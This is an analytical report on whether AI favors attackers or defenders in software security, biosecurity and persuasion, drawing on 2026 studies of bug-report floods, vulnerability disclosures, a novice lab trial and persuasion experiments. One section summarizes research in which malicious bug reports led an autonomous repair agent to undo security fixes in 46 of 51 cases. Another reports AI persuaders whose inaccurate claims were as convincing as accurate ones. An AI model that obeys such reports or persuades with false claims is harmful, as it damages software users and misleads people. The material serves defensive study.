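Patches are delayed largely because they have to wait for people. Neither pipeline in Landolt and colleagues' game includes a step in which someone checks whether a reported flaw is real. This step is often the slowest at curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Stenberg, who leads the project, says that assessing a report takes hours to days, but that the repair is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. AI that writes patches would therefore speed up a step that is already fast.

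False reports also take up the patching team's time. In the starting case of the branching model, the team patches at a rate of 1.0 and new flaws arrive at 0.8. If false reports take up a tenth of the team's time, its patching rate falls to 0.9 and its effective rate halves, from 0.20 to 0.10. The attackers' growth rate is still 0.15, but it now exceeds the team's effective rate, so the expected number of exploits has no limit.

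Real projects have seen far larger workload increases. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, the team behind OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, reports that messages to its security address rose from about 9 a month in 2025 to as many as 70. The team received a little over 400 vulnerability reports in 12 months, and 43 led to a published vulnerability. A false report takes about as much expert attention as a true one, and sometimes more, because it's often harder to show that nobody can exploit a reported flaw.

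Pesoli and colleagues calculate what this checking might cost. In the Firefox test, Anthropic submitted 112 reports and Mozilla, the browser's developer, confirmed 22 vulnerabilities, about one for every five reports. If an expert takes between half an hour and two hours to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking all of them costs between $5,600 and $56,000. That is $255 to $2,545 per confirmed vulnerability, even if the AI search is free. Pesoli and colleagues stress that these amounts are illustrative. The amounts also exclude the cost of writing, reviewing and shipping the patches.

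An attacker also has to check candidates but can stop at the first one that works. With the same 112 reports in random order, an attacker could expect to find a real vulnerability after about five checks, while Mozilla had to check them all.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that the share of vulnerability reports to curl that were valid fell from a long-term rate of 15 percent to 5 percent in 2025, as people sent in flaws that AI models had made up. The maintainers therefore had to read about 20 reports to find a real flaw, instead of about 7. In early 2026 they stopped paying rewards for reports. The reports then improved, partly because the models did, and now the burden is handling good reports, which takes the maintainers hours a day.

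Better reports don't necessarily reduce maintainers' work. Stenberg notes that the new reports take longer to assess, rarely include a fix, and often describe real bugs that don't affect security. Many are duplicates because several people run the same tools. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, published by Infosecurity Magazine, reports that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained in May 2026 that duplicates had made the project's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable."

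Users of the same model can find the same flaws, which creates extra work in handling duplicate reports. Duplicates are also a warning, because if five strangers report the same flaw within a week, an attacker with the same tool has quite possibly found it too.

Some organizations now check AI findings before maintainers see them. GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects in a pilot described in Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026). This moves the work of checking to companies that can pay for it. Other organizations have paused submissions. Google did so for its open-source software reward program on October 1, 2026, after a rise in invalid reports, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Closing a reward program removes an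 incentive to send invalid reports, but it could also discourage skilled researchers. Happe and colleagues say that the number of reports to curl did not fall after its rewards ended.

The pressure on maintainers seems greatest where a flaw would affect the most people. A Linux Foundation survey found that low-quality AI submissions hit large projects hardest and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

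### Where a cost ratio comes from

An attacker could also send false reports. Happe and colleagues write that attacking this way costs three orders of magnitude less than defending. The original study measured something much narrower than the offense-defense balance, though the figure can sound like a measure of that balance when quoted alone.

*Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2025) tested an AI agent that reads bug reports and writes patches without human help. The researchers sent it 51 malicious reports. In some, they asked it to undo an earlier security repair, claiming that the repair was causing trouble. In 46 of the 51 cases, the agent produced a patch that served the attacker's purpose.

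The researchers then compared three costs:

- Writing a malicious report with a small AI model cost about $0.0003.
- Checking a report with the most effective filter cost about $0.003.
- Running the repair agent on a report cost about $0.87.

The well-known ratio compares the cost of a malicious report with the $0.87 cost of running the repair agent, and it is closer to 3,000 than to 1,000. But the repair agent is the service that the attacker abuses, not a defense against the attack, and the project would pay the same $0.87 for an honest report. The defense is the filter, which costs about nine times as much as the malicious report.

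Running the filter first is well worth the cost to the defender, even though the attacker spends less and neither ratio shows the benefit. A project spends about $0.003 per report on the filter and saves an average of $0.41 per malicious report, because the filter stops 47 percent of malicious reports before they reach the repair agent.

The larger problem is that 16 of the 51 attacks got past the best filter combined with an AI review of the finished patches, and that review needed a person to read the AI's comments. An experienced developer and a security specialist found the reports plausible at first glance, but judged that a person who investigated further could stop most of them. Przymus and colleagues did not include that person's time in any of the three costs. At $100 an hour, the lower figure used by Pesoli and colleagues, half a minute of that time costs about as much as running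 the repair agent.

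## Why the balance differs in biology and persuasion

A developer who fixes a software flaw can offer the patch to every user within hours, even if many take weeks to install it. Nobody can update a person's immune system or judgment that way. A model that can help people attack software, spread disease and change minds may therefore help attackers more in some of these areas and defenders more in others.

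Four questions are useful for comparing these domains: whether the defender can cover every point an attacker might choose, how fast a defense spreads, who has to adopt it, and whether one successful attack does lasting harm.

### When shared knowledge helps defenders

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe studied a closely related problem in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019). Scientists who publish research may help people misuse it, but may also help others protect against the misuse. Which effect is larger depends on several factors:

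- whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, for example by discovering it themselves
- whether attackers can understand the research and apply it
- how many more people will look for a solution once they know of the problem
- whether an effective solution exists
- how hard and costly it is to get the solution to everyone who needs it

A simple calculation shows how these factors combine. Suppose harm is proportional to the number of capable attackers and to the share of targets without protection. If publication multiplies the number of capable attackers by g, and leads to protection for a share p of the targets, it multiplies the harm by

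g × (1 − p)

Publishing a software flaw might double the number of attackers who can use it, while the patch reaches 90 percent of users. Harm then falls to 2 × 0.1, or a fifth of what it was. Publishing a discovery about a disease might also double the number of capable attackers, but if it leads to protection for only 30 percent of people, harm rises to 2 × 0.7, or 40 percent more than before. If every attacker already has the knowledge, publication adds no capable attackers (g is 1) and can only help.

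Shevlane and Dafoe observed that AI researchers had borrowed concepts and conclusions from an older debate in computer security, where disclosing a flaw often favors defense. They warned against assuming the same about AI research. In software, attackers can often find a flaw themselves, and the developer can usually write a patch. They contrasted software with locks, pathogens and nuclear research. The owner of a badly designed lock has to replace hardware, a vaccine may take years, and nobody has a reliable defense against nuclear weapons.

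Weaknesses in society are also hard to patch. Someone who uses a model to imitate a relative's voice exploits people's trust in familiar voices, which no developer can fix with an update. Detection is only a limited help, because a program that recognizes fakes protects only those who use it, and a fake picture can humiliate its victim even when everyone knows it is fake.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote before chat assistants were in wide use. A steerable model can explain research to someone who couldn't have understood it alone, which raises g. If g rose from 2 to 10, defenders would have to protect 90 percent of targets, instead of half, to keep harm from rising. The model may also help defenders find a solution, but delivering it to everyone often takes factories, clinics and public trust.

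### Outbreaks and the cost of delay

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* bases its statement that offense has the advantage in biosecurity on *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. Stephen Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarizes the study's five asymmetries. Four of them favor attackers:

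- A pathogen can spread faster than defenders can develop, test, approve, make and distribute a vaccine.
- An attack can cost far less than the vaccines, stockpiles and staff that defenders need.
- An attacker can choose one pathogen, while defenders have to prepare for more than 1,500 known ones and for engineered variants.
- An attacker can fail and try again, while one failure of defense could lead to a global catastrophe.

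Defenders have better access to money, equipment and open science, but this advantage may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

These asymmetries are reasons to expect an offensive advantage, not measurements of one. A count of four against one doesn't show how much each asymmetry matters, and the study isn't mainly about AI. Its point about failure is probably the weakest, since a failed plot can lead the police to the plotters, and repeating a laboratory attempt takes far more work than rerunning a software agent.

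*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that cures would lag behind new pathogens, and notes that many viruses still have no cure. According to *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also thinks attackers have the advantage, but that better technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense.

Delay matters so much in biology because an outbreak can grow exponentially. In an invented example, 100 people have a new disease and the total number of infections doubles every three weeks. A vaccine takes 50 weeks, five for design and 45 for testing, approval, manufacture and distribution. By then, about 10.4 million people have caught the disease. If AI makes design ten times faster, the vaccine arrives after 45.5 weeks, when about 3.7 million have caught it.

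In this example, saving 9 percent of the time prevents about 65 percent of the infections. An attacker who exploits a software flaw at a steady rate would do only about 9 percent less damage if the repair arrived 9 percent sooner. So although AI speeds up only a small part of the work on a vaccine, the time it saves can prevent a large share of the infections. This assumes that the design succeeds, and Pilz and colleagues' example of protein models illustrates that even a very capable model may not find a cure.

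Slowing the spread can help even more. If cleaner indoor air made infections double every four weeks instead of three, only about 580,000 people would have caught the disease by week 50, even without a better vaccine. Turner recommends such broad defenses because they work against many pathogens at once, including unidentified ones. They are also the closest equivalent in biology to the saturation in Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions for OD-scaling, since defenders could never prepare a separate vaccine for every possible variant.

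AI may also help defenders notice an outbreak earlier. In the example, starting the vaccine program three weeks sooner would halve infections. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) expect AI to improve detection and crisis response but also to enable more sophisticated weapons. They propose a research agenda but don't estimate which effect is larger.

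Vaccines have an advantage that most patches lack, because they can protect people who don't take them. If each infected person would infect R others in a population without immunity, an outbreak shrinks once the immune share of the population exceeds

1 − 1/R

With R = 3, an outbreak stops growing once two-thirds of people are immune, which helps protect the remaining third. A clinic that never installs a software patch usually isn't protected by its neighbors' patches in this way. But if a vaccine makes 80 percent of recipients immune and a quarter of people refuse it, only 60 percent become immune, and the outbreak keeps growing.

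Some software is about as hard to patch as a population is to vaccinate. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes critical infrastructure that runs unpatched software for years or even decades. Its operators may be unable to interrupt the service, the developer may have gone out of business, or other equipment may work only with the old version. The offense-defense balance for a power station may therefore be closer to the balance in biology than to the balance for a web browser that updates itself overnight.

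### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how far a chat assistant's advice can make up for a lack of laboratory practice. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

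Over eight weeks, the participants worked independently on five laboratory tasks that together model producing a virus. The language models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

Four people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet-only group. Chance could easily explain this difference.

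There were signs of a modest benefit, though. The group with language models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that language models made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 percent of novices complete a task with the internet alone, this estimate implies that about 28 percent would complete it with a model, with an interval from 15 to 52 percent.

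Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If uplifts of 1.42 on each of three tasks had multiplied, the uplift for the whole sequence would have been about 2.9. They didn't multiply, possibly because the same people tended to fail several tasks with or without a model.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Its designers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet-only group and 40.4 percent of the other group to complete the core sequence. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting doubled odds of success.

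Several findings help explain why the benefit was modest. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words. In the one task where Hong and colleagues could check, people who used the models more did no better than those who used them less.

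The trial is good evidence that AI models' high scores on biology tests didn't translate into a comparable advantage for novices in the laboratory in mid-2025, and it gives later trials a baseline. The result is somewhat reassuring about the models of that time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, multiple companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

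The figure could be higher than 2.62 for later models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since models, interfaces and users' skill at getting help from them are all changing. In software, no model had completed AISI's 32-step attack before April 2026, so a finding about mid-2025 models can become outdated within a year. Progress may be slower where people have to learn a manual skill, but tools that automate laboratory work could reduce the need for that skill.

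The trial also made the work easier in some ways, since it supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately. It tested only novices, not the trained scientists who develop vaccines. Experts can recognize a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so the same models may well help them more. The same is true of an attacker with scientific training.

### Attack and defense when the target is a belief

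A model can persuade without anyone doing physical work, because the text it writes is itself the attempt at persuasion. But it is hard to decide who the attacker is. If one campaign uses a model to argue for a new tax and another uses the same model to argue against it, each can reasonably see itself as defending the public from the other. Changing someone's mind can't be enough to count as an attack, because good teachers do it too.

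Analyzing persuasion requires at least two success functions. In a contest between rival campaigns, success is the change in people's opinions or votes, and each campaign both attacks and defends. A model that helps both equally may leave the outcome unchanged. In a contest between a fraudster and a victim, the fraudster succeeds if the victim forms a false belief or takes a harmful action, and defense is anything that helps the victim notice the deception.

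The number of successes an attacker needs also differs. A fraudster may need to deceive only one employee who can authorize a payment, so the maxim that an attacker has to succeed only once applies. A campaign has to persuade many voters. If 2 percent of voters finish a conversation with its model, and 5 percent of those change their votes as a result, the campaign gains 0.1 percent of all votes, which would decide only a very close election.

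### Experiments with debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how persuasive models are. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

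The model changed opinions more than any group of people did. The table gives changes in points on the 100-point scale, relative to the control group.

| Human persuaders | Preparation or experience | Change they achieved | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
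| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This reduced the AI's lead, estimated separately within each experiment, from 6.0 points to 4.1, though the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

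When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it was only about as persuasive as the coached debaters. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits reduced the number of checkable claims in a typical conversation from about 37 to about 12, and this number predicted persuasion very well across the groups. The model's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply rather than unusual charm or insight.

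In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new bonus about four and a half months later, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

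These results may overstate what a model could do outside an experiment. The participants were paid volunteers who typically talked with a stranger for 14 minutes, and many real voters would leave much sooner. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text, as real canvassers could. A friend or a doctor might also persuade people in ways that a stranger can't.

Each participant in the experiments talked to one persuader, with no opponent and no assistant to check the claims. In terms of the success function, the experiments estimate the attacker's success when the defender invests almost nothing, so even accurate results don't measure an offense-defense balance.

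### Defenses against persuasive models

People are poor at detecting false claims on their own. In these experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Checking each claim by hand would be impractical, since 37 claims at two minutes each would take over an hour.

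A model could do that checking. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract the claims from each conversation and check them through web searches. They ran it only after the conversations, so the experiments don't show whether people would heed warnings about false claims. An assistant that corrects false claims also wouldn't stop a persuader who selects only the true facts that help one side.

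Labels look less promising, because earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. They also cite a 2024 study in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which is direct evidence that a model can correct a false belief. But a 2026 study they cite found that models can also persuade people to adopt such theories, so the technique helps whichever side gets the person to talk.

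A platform could copy the restriction that removed the AI's lead by limiting how fast and how much its users' models write, just as a network owner can slow an intruder. But a model that is only as persuasive as an elite debater can still hold thousands of conversations at once, and the limit wouldn't apply on a platform the attacker runs.

Equal access wouldn't necessarily make a contest between campaigns fair, either. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that supply the models could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If a model wrote 37 claims for one campaign and refused to write any for the other, both would have the same subscription but very different investments in the success function.

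### One model in three domains

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends spreading dual-use technology widely if it favors defense, and restricting it if it favors offense and could cause a catastrophe. A general-purpose model can fit both descriptions, each in a different domain. A developer might reasonably let every clinic use the model to find software flaws, but have it answer dangerous biological requests only for vetted scientists. Averaging the domains into one score would hide the reason for treating them differently.

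| Question | Software | Biology | Persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the defender cover every point? | Perhaps within one program, if repairs outpace new flaws; rarely across an old network | Not one pathogen at a time; clean air and similar measures cover many at once | No; there are too many people, topics and claims |
| How fast does a defense spread? | Hours to ship and often weeks to install, but years in some infrastructure | Often months or years, while the outbreak grows | A checking tool can spread quickly, but people may not use or trust it |
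| Who has to adopt it? | Whoever runs each system, unless updates are automatic | Enough people to stop the spread | Each person, or the platform that carries the conversation |
| Does one success do lasting harm? | Stolen data stays stolen, but good backups can restore a service | It can, because a pathogen spreads by itself | Most changes of opinion fade within months, but a vote or payment may be impossible to reverse |

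## What history and the measurements of 2026 show

Weapons, computers and biology have all changed enormously, yet attackers haven't gained a lasting advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) concluded from this record that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance bears the burden of proof. More direct evidence became available in 2026, when researchers could count the flaws that defenders disclosed and attackers exploited after some defenders got early access to a powerful model.

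### Six centuries of war deaths

Tabarrok's main evidence is a graph of deaths in war per head of world population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies greatly from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. It was about the same in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft.

Two other technologies fit the pattern. The price of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s, yet computer viruses and ransomware don't threaten a large share of the online economy. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, and biological attacks haven't noticeably increased.

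Tabarrok tentatively suggests that the balance is stable because every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. On this view, a technology that makes attack easier gives nobody a clear advantage. The researcher Wei Dai replied in a comment on the essay that this doesn't apply to someone who wants to destroy the world with an engineered pathogen and has nothing to defend. The argument applies only partly to a gang that hacks a hospital, because the gang has to protect a few rented servers while the hospital has to keep all its operations running.

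O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, objected that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. A balance holds between particular opponents, while the world's death rate also depends on how often states fight and for how long. Offense-defense theory predicts that easy attack causes more wars, but also that strong defense makes wars longer, as in the First World War. A flat death rate could therefore hide large shifts in the balance.

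O'Keefe thinks changes in territory would be a better guide. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, far more than the four most powerful groups could have held in prehistory. This suggests conquest has often succeeded, though it doesn't show which technologies made it easier. Another critic, Ben Stewart, argued that Tabarrok would have to account for castles, which favored defense until cannons could break their walls.

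The graph's logarithmic scale also makes the death rate look steadier than it was. On such a scale, a rise from 1 to 10 deaths per 100,000 people looks as large as a rise from 10 to 100. In a world of 8 billion people, the first adds 720,000 deaths a year and the second adds 7.2 million. O'Keefe accepts this criticism but agrees with Tabarrok that the lack of a long-run trend is interesting.

The worst wars seem to have become deadlier. O'Keefe reads the graph as showing no conflict above 100 deaths per 100,000 people before 1600 and several in each century since. A commenter offered a different explanation, which O'Keefe called a good point. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the country's population but barely affected the world's death rate, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet. The peaks may have risen because more countries fought at the same time, even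 if war was no deadlier for each of them.

Past data are least informative about rare catastrophes. The writer gwern noted that nuclear powers could have built far more destructive bombs than they did, and that probably fewer than ten states were ever in a position to consider it. A technology with a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe would have about an even chance of causing none in 70 years (0.99⁷⁰ is about 0.49), so 70 years without one would be weak evidence that the technology was safe.

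Keeping outcomes stable can also become more expensive. Tabarrok reports that American military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, reaching nearly five times the original amount. Under the contest success function, the balance has moved toward offense if the defender's investment grows faster than the attacker's while the attacker's success stays the same. Tabarrok gives no figures for attackers' spending, so we can't tell from the stable damage whether this happened.

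History is a fair reason to doubt that AI will bring sudden ruin, but a weak reason to think that the offense-defense balance stays the same. O'Keefe adds that even a temporary offensive advantage can be enough for a permanent conquest.

### Thirteen firms with early access

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic publicly launched Project Glasswing, a program that gave selected partners access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. The partners used the model to search their own and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic's rules already barred companies controlled from China or Russia, and independent security researchers didn't get access either.

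*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used this division to estimate the effect of access. It compares 13 large American organizations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, mainly with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026, and measures how much faster one group's vulnerability disclosures grew than the other's. If disclosures tripled at a firm with access and grew by half at firms without it, the estimated effect of access would be a doubling.

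By this method, access raised disclosures by about 120 percent, adding 36 per firm each month to an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities, which allow unusually serious damage, rose by about 150 percent. The increase also included flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, so the firms were finding more than the mistakes that make a program crash.

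Mosk found little sign that the firms were publishing old findings they had kept back. Disclosures delayed by more than three months didn't increase, while those made sooner rose sharply. The firms' own security teams published about 32 vulnerabilities per firm each month after gaining access, up from 4. They accounted for about a third of the total rise, and the rest came from outsiders or unnamed finders.

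The result does not depend on any single firm. When Mosk left out each of the 13 firms in turn, the estimated increase stayed between about 100 and 140 percent. Mosk also found no effect when the analysis used a false launch date one year earlier, as expected if the two groups had been growing at similar rates.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The 13 firms, which Anthropic didn't choose at random, make some of the world's most widely used software and can act on a long list of flaws. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what a small software company or a clinic would do with the same model.

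The Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison too. Even the 27 best known disclosed only about five vulnerabilities a month each before the launch, and the two with the most disclosures during the study make routers. Chinese law requires firms to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what researchers may publish. If the government had tightened these rules in April 2026, the comparison would have exaggerated the effect of access. Mosk found no evidence of such tightening, and Chinese disclosures rose from 157 to 193 a month.

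A second comparison, with 26 large firms outside China, gives a much smaller increase of about 40 percent. This may be mainly because the comparison stops in May, before Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organizations. The increase relative to Chinese firms was also modest in the first two months, at about 27 and 68 percent above the February level.

Other models may have contributed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and Chinese firms couldn't use that model either. When Mosk allowed for a separate jump from February onward, the additional increase from Mythos Preview fell to about 63 percent. This estimate may be too low, because the February jump includes March, when many partners were already using Mythos Preview.

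The evidence that defenders found more flaws is therefore good, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain. The study also compares Mythos Preview with whatever tools other firms had, including Chinese AI models, rather than with no AI.

### Repairs that kept pace

Mosk found no sign that the extra discoveries had overwhelmed the people who repair software. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers, records when it reports each flaw and when the maker fixes it. Relative to other companies, the 13 firms repaired these flaws at least as fast as before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Organizations that distribute versions of Linux also passed on repairs as quickly as before, typically within a day.

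These figures cover only flaws that had been fixed and disclosed. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, most of them still undisclosed, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. At the launch, Anthropic wrote that over 99 percent of the vulnerabilities it had found itself were still unpatched. Mosk's estimate could therefore miss a large backlog of flaws not yet fixed or disclosed.

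The study also has no data on whether patches are installed. A patch from Microsoft counts as a repair even if a clinic never installs it.

### Why the exploited share fell

Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. This is the most encouraging result in the table.

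| Outcome for the Glasswing firms | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6%, possibly by chance |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7%, possibly by chance | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when published | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
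| Number exploited within three months | Too few Chinese cases for a reliable estimate | No clear change |

The last row changes how the others should be interpreted, because it shows that attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's newly disclosed Glasswing vulnerabilities within three months, both before and after the launch. Mosk's figures for each firm add up to about 340 disclosures a month before the launch and 675 in April and May. If 6.5 were exploited in each case, the share would fall from 1.9 percent to just under 1 percent even if no attacks were prevented. The rise in disclosures therefore accounts for most of the 1.2-point drop in the second comparison.

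When a firm finds a flaw by scanning its code, usually nobody was exploiting it, whereas firms often learn of a zero-day because someone has detected an attack. Adding thousands of scanned flaws to the total therefore almost automatically makes zero-days a smaller share of it. Mosk calls this effect dilution and describes the decline in the share as "suggestive rather than established."

If defenders were finding flaws just before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should have fallen as well, and it didn't. But before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so the benefit could still come later. The Glasswing firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect in half a year.

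The counts are also too imprecise to show that attacks stayed constant. The three-month estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of almost 40 percent. The one-month estimate is too uncertain to rule out a doubling of attacks, although Mosk concludes that the counts do rule it out.

Another weakness is that the results depend on whether and when attacks are detected, especially in the comparison with China. Among exploited vulnerabilities published before the launch, the first evidence of an attack typically appeared on the day of publication for Glasswing firms and 175 days after publication for Chinese firms. A one-month window therefore misses most known attacks on Chinese products. The main comparison counts only eight vulnerabilities in Chinese firms' products that attackers exploited within three months, so a few more detected attacks would noticeably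 change the Chinese rate.

The number of Glasswing vulnerabilities with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. Researchers publish much of this code as a demonstration, but criminals can use it too. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. If so, cheaper AI labor could let them use more of the exploits already available.

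### When only the defender has the model

This study measures a change in the defender's capability while attackers keep their old tools. A model that anyone can instruct changes what both attackers and defenders can do, so even a perfect version of the study couldn't show what happens when everyone has Mythos Preview.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's discovery model shows how different the two effects can be. Suppose a program has ten vulnerabilities, and an attacker and a defender each find two of them independently. The attacker can expect to have 1.6 zero-days. If a new AI model helps only the defender, who then finds five, the expected number falls to 1. If the attacker also uses the model and finds five, the number rises to 2.5. A study of the first change would correctly find that the model had reduced zero-days by more than a third, but once both sides used it, zero-days would be more than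 half again as high as they were originally.

The head start would still help the defender. If the defender repaired five flaws before the attacker got the model, and each side then found half of the remaining five, the attacker could expect 1.25 zero-days instead of 2.5.

Attackers may also choose different targets. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who report flaws for payment or credit. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Part of the decline may continue an earlier trend. The shift helps the other firms, because these researchers help to repair what they find. Criminals have the same reason to move from well-searched code to less closely examined software, but they wouldn't report the flaws they found.

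### Firefox and the flood of disclosures

In *The zero-days are numbered*, a hopeful account of its work on the Firefox browser, Mozilla reports that version 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities it had found with an early version of Mythos Preview. According to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026), Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, which means that an attacker might exploit them when a user merely visits a malicious page. Mozilla fixed 423 vulnerabilities in April, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025.

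Mozilla argues that browser security used to favor attackers because defenders couldn't search the whole attack surface. Automated tools missed some kinds of flaw, and an attacker could pay an expert to spend months looking for one of these. Mozilla says it has found no kind of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview can't. If that holds, defenders can cheaply find flaws that used to take months of paid expert work, and because "the defects are finite," they could eventually find every flaw.

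This is a prediction of saturation, which the figures don't yet confirm. A model that can find every kind of flaw may still miss individual flaws. Mythos Preview found twelve times as many vulnerabilities as the 22 found in the earlier search with Opus 4.6. The searches may have differed in length and scope, but if flaws were running out, they should have become harder to find. In the PROBE tests described earlier, the best model found only about a fifth of the bugs that maintainers later fixed, though most of those weren't security flaws.

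Mozilla is also an unusually capable defender. Its staff put other work aside to handle the findings, and people designed Firefox to be understandable. Mozilla warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, in which case flaws might multiply faster than anyone could find them.

The rise in disclosures extends far beyond one browser. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a data set from a research organization that tracks AI trends, counts 4,235 published vulnerabilities in October 2025 and 17,004 in October 2026. The share rated high or critical rose from 41 to 50 percent, so the increase isn't mainly trivial reports.

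The rise is steeper still among 21 major software makers and open-source projects. Before the announcement of Mythos Preview, they had never published more than about 490 high or critical vulnerabilities in a month (Epoch AI, 2026). They published about 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July. Some of the increase may come from greater interest in looking for flaws, and organizations often revise severity ratings later.

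The number of disclosed flaws is a poor measure of the balance because it can rise for good or bad reasons. A thousand new disclosures might mean that defenders found old flaws or that developers wrote new ones. Attackers can also learn from each disclosure about a flaw that somebody may not have patched.

### Attacks after the record patches

Martin noted in September 2026 that the number of patches had reached a record without a comparable rise in attacks. Microsoft's July patch release is an example. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, counted 622 vulnerabilities in that release, plus 427 in the code on which Microsoft builds its Edge browser. Attackers had already exploited two of the 622.

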